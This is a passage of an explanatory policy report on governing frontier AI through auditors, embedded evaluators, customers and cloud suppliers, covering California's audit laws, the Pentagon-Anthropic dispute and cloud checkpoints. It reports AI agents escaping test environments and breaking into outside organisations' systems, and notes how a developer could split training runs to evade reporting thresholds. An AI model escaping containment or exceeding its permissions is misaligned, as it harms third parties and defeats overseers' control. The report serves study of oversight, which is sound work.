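Other proposals would have private inspectors judge the risks themselves. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments decide what level of safety they want and license private regulators to achieve it. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators.

For example, a government might decide that AI agents must almost never escape from a test environment, and license three private regulators. Each writes its own detailed rules, such as how to cut off internet access, and inspects the developers that choose it. If agents keep escaping from one regulator's clients, the government revokes its licence and those developers must choose another regulator. The government has to measure escapes but doesn't have to know how to prevent them.

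Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make certification voluntary and reward it with protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of a model. Weil (2026) notes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the nonprofit Fathom turned this proposal into model legislation. The bodies that inspect developers under such laws are usually called independent verification organisations.

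Legal protection that depends on meeting a standard gives a developer a financial reason to meet it. If a developer has a 5 percent chance each year of losing a $400 million lawsuit over misuse, full protection is worth $20 million a year, so it would gain by meeting any standard that costs less than that. But Weil points out that the developer would then have less reason to take precautions the standard doesn't include.

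### What California enacted

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, started out close to Ball's idea. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. The private certifying bodies would have had to withdraw certification from models that no longer met their requirements.

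The enacted text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither provision. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organisation. The agency must consider each applicant's expertise and independence, and set procedures for suspending an organisation that misrepresents its findings or has a conflict of interest. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

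Hiring a verification organisation is voluntary, and a developer that does so gets neither state endorsement nor protection from lawsuits. Under the law, an audit carried out to one of the agency's standards is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI. If a hospital sued over damage caused by an AI agent, the developer could show the court its audit, and the hospital could argue that the auditor had missed the fault. A court would probably have considered the audit anyway, so the law gives a verified developer very little benefit.

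The state can punish a bad verifier by ending its designation, but it grants developers no approval that it could withdraw. It therefore has no power over developers comparable to the nuclear board's power over training programmes.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or conduct the audits the law covers, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines these as audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or accept an audit if they have an interest likely to impair their independence. An earlier draft would also have barred them from working for the company for a year after the audit. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register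 and refer the case to the Attorney General.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. Its representative, Laura Bennett, called it "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. Until people agree on what a good test is, it will be hard to keep auditors who use poor tests off the register, though those with a financial stake in a developer can be excluded. SB 813's working groups are supposed to help reach that agreement, and they have barely a year before the register opens if the agency finishes its criteria on time.

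### Audit laws and the White House accord

Other governments have considered stronger measures. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Connecticut enacted a pilot in spring 2026 that allows its consumer protection department to approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates will help companies in court without fully shielding them. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. The federal bill comes closest to nuclear accreditation because a regulator would see even the findings that were unfavourable to the developer.

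Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". For now, the national commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies promised to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks the promise risks only its reputation. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, reported that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to.

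### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge, saying evaluators would have "employee-like access".

Outside evaluators had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluation organisation that wanted to do embedded work itself, but its argument is sound, because an evaluator who sees only the finished model can't inspect the test environment from which an earlier version escaped or find out how staff responded to warnings.

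Anthropic moved first. On 18 September it named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and on 15 October it announced that six employees of the nonprofit METR had begun work inside the company. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms for three of the teams differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
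|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Code, data and training results for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Its own conclusions, but OpenAI can request redactions of the evidence | Its own report, but nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

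These terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, among others.

METR has the strongest position of Anthropic's independent evaluators. It can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted, and Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

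OpenAI has given its evaluators less access than Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff whom OpenAI has not approved. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

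Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said talking with employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought that the programme plausibly met the White House accord but not Altman's earlier pledge, and that Goodfire's role looked like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

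Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, a cautious employee might now avoid telling an evaluator about a problem.

### Who chooses and pays the referee

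The main objection to these schemes is that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Weil, a law professor, expects developers to shop for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies. SB 813 bars verifiers from accepting fees that depend on their findings, but it lets developers choose and pay them, so a strict verifier may not be hired again.

Suppose a verifier has two clients, each paying $20 million a year. If it refuses to certify one of them, it loses that client's $20 million. If it wrongly certifies that client and the state finds out, it loses its licence and all $40 million. The verifier therefore loses less on average by being lenient if the state has less than an even chance of finding out. The problem is worse in AI than in most industries because there are so few frontier developers, and losing one could ruin a small verifier.

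Supporters reply that the government can revoke the licences of lenient verifiers. Weil answers that the government would need enough experts to second-guess the verifiers, and that with those experts it would have less need for verifiers. This is fair, but checking some of an auditor's work takes fewer people than doing all of it. In the Gujarat experiment, engineers rechecked only a fifth of the pollution readings. A state with several competent verifiers to choose from could also copy that experiment's random assignment and central payment of auditors.

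Another reply is that Underwriters Laboratories (UL) tests electrical products for the manufacturers that pay it and still has a good reputation. Weil argues that this works because people who buy a toaster are the ones it might burn, so they want honest tests. But a rogue AI agent may attack a company that never bought anything from its developer. UL also built its reputation while working for fire insurers, which paid when buildings burned down.

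He would therefore require developers to buy liability insurance and let the insurers hire the evaluators. Evaluators would then answer to a company that loses money if they miss a problem. But he concedes that for extreme catastrophes, which no insurer could pay for, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would keep public oversight for these risks because they are the ones that worry many AI researchers most.

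Nonprofit evaluators can reduce their dependence on the companies they assess by refusing payment. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. But Transluce still depends on OpenAI for access, and it hopes to do a larger assessment in early 2027 on terms the two have not yet agreed. It has promised to publish which requests for information OpenAI refused, which should make it harder for OpenAI to influence the findings unnoticed.

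Accenture's independence is more doubtful. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two already run a joint business group. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators signed an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but a harsh report could still damage a valuable partnership.

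### Mistakes by a shared evaluator

Outside evaluators can also cause accidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests run with an outside evaluation firm. The models were supposed to stay in sealed test environments, but a misconfiguration let them reach the internet.

An evaluation firm that works for several developers can repeat the same mistake at each of them. If the firm's template for test environments leaves internet access on, every developer that uses the template has the fault, and one developer's tests won't reveal it in another's. But a shared evaluator can also warn the other developers as soon as it finds the fault at one. Such warnings were one of INPO's main benefits for nuclear plants.

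METR already does a large share of the independent auditing of AI developers. It has a team inside Anthropic, is due to assess OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, examined the Hugging Face attack and is investigating Anthropic's test failures. If METR tends to miss a certain type of problem, that problem may go undetected at both companies. Having a different firm check each test environment would reduce this risk, though few organisations have the expertise.

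### What a bad report can change

Accounts of the embedded teams' terms mention no power to halt training or delay a release. Transluce can take disputes about access and redactions to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full report. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release over safety concerns, so access to the committee is the closest thing the evaluators have to a power to stop one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

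Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change, while an evaluator such as METR can publish a warning but has to rely on others to act on it.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Frank evaluation reports could help regulators bring such cases, but that could also make developers more anxious to redact the reports.

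Customers might also enforce safety norms by leaving developers that break them. Suppose a developer would have to spend $30 million a year to isolate its test environments properly, and would lose $500 million a year if all its business customers left. If outsiders have a 20 percent chance of discovering poor isolation without embedded evaluators, the spending pays for itself only if at least 30 percent of that business would leave upon discovery. If embedded evaluators raise the chance to 80 percent and can publish what they find, the threshold falls to 7.5 percent. But if no customer reads the reports, the developer still saves $30 million a year by not isolating its test environments properly.

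## Companies and governments as buyers of AI

Large companies check an AI vendor before signing a contract, much as oil companies check a tanker before hiring it. Most of these checks protect the customer's own data and money, so a vendor can pass them while its developers run experiments that endanger other people.

### How a bank vets a vendor

Suppose a bank wants to buy an AI agent that answers customers' messages and can issue refunds. The bank's risk team sends the vendor a questionnaire, which can have hundreds of questions, and asks for supporting documents. One common document is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses the vendor's controls on security and sometimes on privacy and a few other subjects, but not whether the agent gives good answers. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked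 over several months.

The bank's questions might include these:

| Question | Subject |
|---|---|
| Will the vendor train its models on our customers' messages? | Privacy |
| Who can read the messages, and when does the vendor delete them? | Privacy |
| Do the vendor's staff need a second proof of identity to log in? | Security |
| Can a customer trick the agent into issuing a refund? | Security and model safety |
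| How often does the agent give false or harmful advice? | Model safety |
| Can the agent exceed its permissions, and who can shut it off? | Model safety |
| How does the developer isolate risky tests of unreleased models? | Model safety |

The bank has the least reason to ask the last question, about isolation, although poor isolation allowed OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The vendor may not know the answer, because many vendors build products on models that other companies trained.

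In the contract that follows, the vendor usually promises not to train on the bank's data, to report any breach of it within a fixed time, and to indemnify the bank, meaning pay its losses from certain claims, such as a copyright lawsuit. Vendors often cap their liability. If the cap is one year's fees of $600,000 and the agent wrongly refunds $2 million, the bank loses at least $1.4 million. A clause about breaches of the bank's data would not normally require a developer to tell the bank that one of the developer's agents had broken into another company.

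At renewal the bank asks for a new SOC 2 report and reviews anything that went wrong during the year. By then it has connected the agent to its own systems and trained its staff, so its threat to leave is less credible than before it signed.

### Shared questionnaires and certificates

Vendors answer much the same questions for every large customer, so several groups have tried to reduce the repeated work. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a standard questionnaire on AI and a public registry where vendors can post their answers. A vendor can rely on its own assessment or also have an outside body certify it to ISO/IEC 42001. HITRUST, which began in health care, certifies the security of AI systems after an outside assessor has checked them. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals, has designed a standard form on which vendors describe a product's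 purpose, data and known risks.

Banks have shared vendor inspections before. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and other large American companies founded TruSight, which assessed each supplier once and shared the results with several companies. It assessed suppliers in general, not specifically AI suppliers.

These schemes save time, but most of the information they share concerns security and paperwork. AIUC-1 tests how an agent behaves, which is closer to what the bank needs to know. Participation is hard to compare across the schemes because a listing may cover one product or a whole company. Vendors may also rate themselves too generously in their answers, as tanker managers do when they score themselves.

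### One inspection report for many buyers

An inspection report on a frontier model could borrow its form from SIRE, the tanker inspection programme. It would contain:

- the exact version of the model and the tools it could use during testing;
- how often it exceeded its permissions, and in how many attempts;
- whether an inspector could get out of the developer's test environment;
- incidents over the past year and what the developer changed afterwards;
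- the developer's reply.

Like a SIRE report, it would probably leave out an overall pass or fail, to avoid trouble with competition law.

Cost is one obstacle. If a thorough inspection cost $3 million, no customer with a $600,000 contract would pay for one, but 1,000 customers could buy the report for $3,000 each. A developer that released six versions a year would need six inspections, which would raise each customer's share to $18,000 a year. A bank could still afford that if enough other customers also paid.

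Frequent new versions are less of a problem for a customer that runs a fixed copy of a model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, a copy of Claude does not change once the department has installed it, and Anthropic must train a new model to replace it. The department and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it, by giving it realistic tasks and comparing its behaviour with earlier results and with human responses. A report on such a copy would stay accurate for longer than a report on a ship, which starts to deteriorate again after the inspection. It would be less informative about a service whose developer can replace the model at any time.

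The hardest obstacle is that buyers rarely pay for harm to third parties. Suppose a bank can save $2 million a year by choosing the cheaper of two models, but the cheaper one adds a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that does $500 million of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $5 million a year. If the bank would bear only 2 percent of it, through lawsuits or a worse reputation, its expected loss is $100,000. That is far less than the bank would save, so it would buy the cheaper model even if an accurate inspection report disclosed the risk.

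A government has more reason than a company to care about outsiders, since it answers to many of the people an accident would hurt. It also buys on a scale that few companies can match.

### What governments ask for

Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), many American government agencies can already rely on a single security review of a cloud service. In June 2025 Claude received authorisation at FedRAMP High, the programme's most demanding level. The review examines how well a service protects government information, so a model that gives dangerous advice could still pass.

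In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22, which requires agencies to write AI contracts that bar vendors from training commercial models on the government's non-public data without consent. In December 2025, it issued another, which requires agencies to demand that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral. Neither memorandum requires vendors to show that their unreleased models cannot escape from a test.

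The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, tried to go further in March 2026. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contracting officers to insert it in contracts for AI capabilities. The first of its six main duties was to disclose every AI system used in the work, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). It also covered system changes and performance standards. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) pointed out that the clause would have overridden a vendor's own commercial terms, including terms the government had accepted before.

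That last provision could have removed safety rules as well as added them. The draft gave the government a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", so a vendor's ban on a dangerous but legal use would have had no force. According to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), GSA first allowed only a short time for comments, then extended the deadline to 3 April and postponed the clause. The revised version, published on 17 June, dropped the broad licence. It also capped what a contractor could owe when the government stopped using a system, and required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix problems before ending a contract for a breach, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The new draft focused on protecting government data in language models.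 It was still a proposal on 20 July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins described it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

European public bodies can use model contract clauses that focus more on the AI system itself. A group supported by the European Commission updated them in 2025, with a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other uses. Under the full version, the supplier must manage risks throughout the contract, keep technical records and let people oversee the system. The clauses are optional, so their effect depends on how many buyers insist on them.

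### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used its buying power in 2026 to remove a vendor's restrictions. Anthropic had always barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department accepted those terms for some time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

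In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department began to discuss putting Claude on a new military platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required similar wording in "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured".

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the terms.

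The department mainly argued that the law and the armed forces, not a private company, should decide how to use a weapon. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company for permission if they needed an exception. He also feared that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a war. This is also partly a safety argument, because soldiers could die if a defensive system did not work.

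On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He told its executives that the department had many other vendors. Anthropic was in effect a supplier trying to enforce a safety norm on its customer, but it lacked one of the conditions for doing so because the customer could easily switch to another vendor.

When the deadline came, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the department and others up to six months to switch. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

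These measures threatened Anthropic with far more than the loss of one customer. The July agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, but Anthropic feared that the full set of restrictions would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, at least 20 times as much. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the dispute. One partner switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons.

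### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, and that it should have let Anthropic respond before punishing it. The law in her case, Section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, which did not describe a company openly insisting on its contract terms. Lin stressed that the department was free to buy from someone else, but it had no power to order its contractors to boycott Anthropic.

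She also thought the technical case was weak. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model it had already delivered. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. It had also kept seeking a deal, and on 4 March Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close".

The appeals court in Washington, D.C. had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the needs of an army at war, as MeriTalk reported. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Its case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers attempts by "any person", not just an adversary, to "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the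 Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

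The two courts' technical findings are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Anthropic cannot change a model that the department already has, but it could train the next one to refuse more tasks. The department tests new models before using them, and Lin noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why this testing would not be enough. Tests can miss a refusal that happens only in rare circumstances, so the worry has some basis, but it applies to every developer that trains its models to refuse anything.

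This makes the appeals court's reading of the law a problem for safety. Developers commonly train models to refuse to help with dangerous tasks, and a customer such as a hospital might insist on it. Under the ruling, the same training can help justify excluding a developer from defence work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that contractors must now "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In October, seventeen former national security officials warned that companies would be discouraged from building safeguards the department might dislike, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

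In practice, the ruling allows less than Hegseth first announced. The department can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. Government lawyers told the California court that the designation at issue there would not stop contractors from using Claude for their other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. By September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

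On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

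### Rivals' terms and the government's other purchases

OpenAI has since described limits that sound much like Anthropic's. In July 2026 it said its contracts with the department did not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If OpenAI's limits are as strict as they sound, the department probably objected to something about Anthropic other than its restrictions, which would support Lin's view. OpenAI's limits may instead be easier for the department to set aside. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", but he was writing about a rival that had just replaced his company.

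The government also kept using Anthropic products that it strongly wanted. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's cybersecurity model Mythos in the spring. On 1 December Anthropic opened a newer version to approved government security teams through an Amazon cloud service, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). In this case the vendor vets the buyer, because teams must pass Anthropic's checks before using the model.

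Some organisations in an earlier trial of Mythos reported finding at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months. Anthropic did not publish how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed. The consulting firm Booz Allen said one of its analysts had used the model to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that would once have taken a larger team several months. A customer that expects to save this much labour will tolerate a lot before it leaves.

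### Customers after the July incidents

There is little public evidence that customers left OpenAI or Anthropic, or delayed buying from them, because the companies' models attacked outside organisations during tests. The best-documented loss of business in 2026 came from the Pentagon dispute, which was about a vendor's restrictions, not its accidents, and began months before those attacks became public.

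Some customers may have complained privately or asked for better terms. Others may be waiting for their contracts to end, so many decisions would not show up until 2027. But customers can move fairly quickly when they see a threat to their own business, as the partner that dropped Claude for its Food and Drug Administration work did within six months of Trump's order. An attack on somebody else's computers threatens customers less.

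Contract terms would be better evidence of whether buyers care about safety than surveys, which could easily mislead because a buyer may mean the safety of its own data. A bank worried about incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, for example, could require its vendor to report any escape from a test environment, whoever was harmed, and reserve the right to cancel without a fee. If many large customers demanded such a clause and developers accepted it, that would show that buyers had begun to care about more than the safety of their own data.

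## Cloud and computing suppliers

A frontier developer can survive losing some customers, but it can't train or run its models without computing power. It needs hundreds of thousands of AI chips, along with buildings, electricity and fast connections between the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of this from cloud companies, which could make safety a condition of the rental. Cloud companies also sell finished models to other businesses, and could refuse to sell any they thought unsafe.

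### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to roughly five million Nvidia H100 chips (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). All Chinese companies combined had about 5 percent.

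The wider cloud market, which includes ordinary business computing, is also concentrated. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) puts Amazon's share at 26 percent, Microsoft's at 19 percent and Google's at 16 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined share was 61 percent, compared with the 63 percent that Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reported a year earlier.

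Developers differ in how much they depend on these companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) offers tentative estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Computing power, in H100 equivalents | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly its own data centres |
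| Google DeepMind | Perhaps just under 2 million | Google's own |
| Meta's AI division | Probably less than OpenAI | Mostly Meta's own |

A cloud company has the most power over OpenAI and Anthropic, but both have been adding suppliers. OpenAI has signed deals with Google and Amazon. Anthropic has added CoreWeave and agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one data centre and part of another from xAI, a direct rival that now belongs to SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly also want to own some of their computing hardware, and Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

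Losing one supplier would still hurt Anthropic. Amazon's campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100 equivalents for the company at the end of 2025, possibly as much as half of Anthropic's total. Replacing that capacity quickly would be difficult, because computing was so scarce by May 2026 that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent that year.

Chip makers have less continuing influence because they sell their product outright. Nvidia could refuse a developer's next order, but it couldn't stop the developer from using chips it already had. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Refusing one of them would therefore cost Nvidia 10 to 13 percent of that revenue on average. Google could best withstand a refusal because it designs most of its own AI chips.

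### What the terms of service allow

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, has an acceptable use policy (2021) that forbids all customers from using its services "for any illegal or fraudulent activity" or "to violate the rights of others". An AI agent that broke into another company's computers from Amazon's servers would probably breach both clauses, but neither clause requires a developer to isolate its tests.

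Amazon has stricter rules for its AI services. AWS forbids customers to use them "to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorization or control". Customers that use AI for decisions affecting people's health, safety or rights must assess the risks and arrange suitable human oversight. If Amazon asks, they must also say what they plan to use the services for and whether they are complying with the policy. These rules may not apply to a developer that rents only chips.

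If a customer's content breaks the law or an important term of the agreement, AWS notifies the customer and may ask them to remove it. If the customer doesn't act within two business days, AWS may remove the content or suspend the service. Although this deadline is short for a contract dispute, it is a slow way to stop an agent that is attacking someone.

It is unclear whether any cloud company has enforced such clauses against a frontier developer. A developer that fixed a problem within two days of a warning would have little reason to announce it. The largest developers may also have negotiated their own contracts, with terms that outsiders can't see.

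### Selling models through a marketplace

Businesses can also use a developer's models through cloud marketplaces such as Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock. The cloud company runs the finished model on its own chips and shares the revenue with the developer. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has no operational control over the computing Microsoft uses for this. Epoch AI estimates that including it would raise OpenAI's total by around 25 percent.

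A marketplace can drop a single model without interrupting the developer's research. It can also see more of how customers use models than a company that only rents out chips. For example, Microsoft may store what customers type and what the model produces in previews of its generative AI features to look for abuse.

Cloud companies' published rules mostly cover customers' behavior. Microsoft, for instance, requires all customers of its AI services to follow a code of conduct "in good faith". If Microsoft or Amazon sets safety conditions for listing a developer's model, they are probably in private contracts. Cloud companies do help check new versions of Claude before the Defense Department uses them, which provides some precedent for testing by suppliers.

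A cloud marketplace could require a developer to supply independent test results, report serious incidents and accept the removal of any version that proves dangerous. Suppose a marketplace brings a developer $1 billion a year, and customers accounting for 80 percent of that revenue would buy the model elsewhere if the marketplace dropped it. The developer would lose $200 million a year, so it would have reason to spend $30 million on isolated test environments to stay listed. The conditions would also have to cover tests of unreleased models, because OpenAI was still testing the agents when they attacked Hugging Face.

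### Cloud companies as checkpoints

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies help governments enforce AI rules, much as banks help them catch money launderers. The companies would protect models from theft, keep records, check what customers do, and restrict those that break the rules. Only customers that use enough computing for frontier AI would face close scrutiny.

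A check on a large training run might work like this:

1. A customer asks for tens of thousands of connected chips, and the cloud company confirms who it is.
2. The customer declares what it will run and shows that it has notified the government, if the law requires it.
3. The cloud company compares the declaration with its own records of chip use, electricity and network traffic.
4. If they don't match, it asks for an explanation and may report the customer to a regulator.
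5. It can then reduce the customer's computing, stop the suspicious job or close the account.

A cloud company can work out the most computing a customer could have used from billing records alone. If a customer rents 50,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can do a thousand trillion operations a second, the customer can do at most about 260 trillion trillion operations. If the law required developers to report training runs above 100 trillion trillion operations, the cloud company would know to ask questions.

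It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Heim and colleagues cite a study in which software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs could distinguish types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. They warn that the jobs in such studies were more uniform than real ones, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high. For example, if 20 of a cloud company's 2,000 large jobs are frontier training runs, software with that error rate would flag 19 of them but also wrongly flag 99 other jobs.

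A developer could also split its work between suppliers. In the example above, it could train for 20 days on each of three clouds, moving the unfinished model each time. Each cloud company would see at most 86 trillion trillion operations, below the reporting limit. Heim and colleagues therefore want cloud companies to report in a standard way, so that someone can add up the totals.

The biggest limitation for safety is that cloud companies normally can't look at a customer's code or data. Without that access, they can't confirm that a developer ran a particular safety test, and they can't shut down a single model. They can close the developer's whole account, but that is too drastic for most faults. A railroad can measure a bad wheel from beside the track, but a cloud company can't tell from electricity use whether a test environment is secure.

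### US rules on identifying customers

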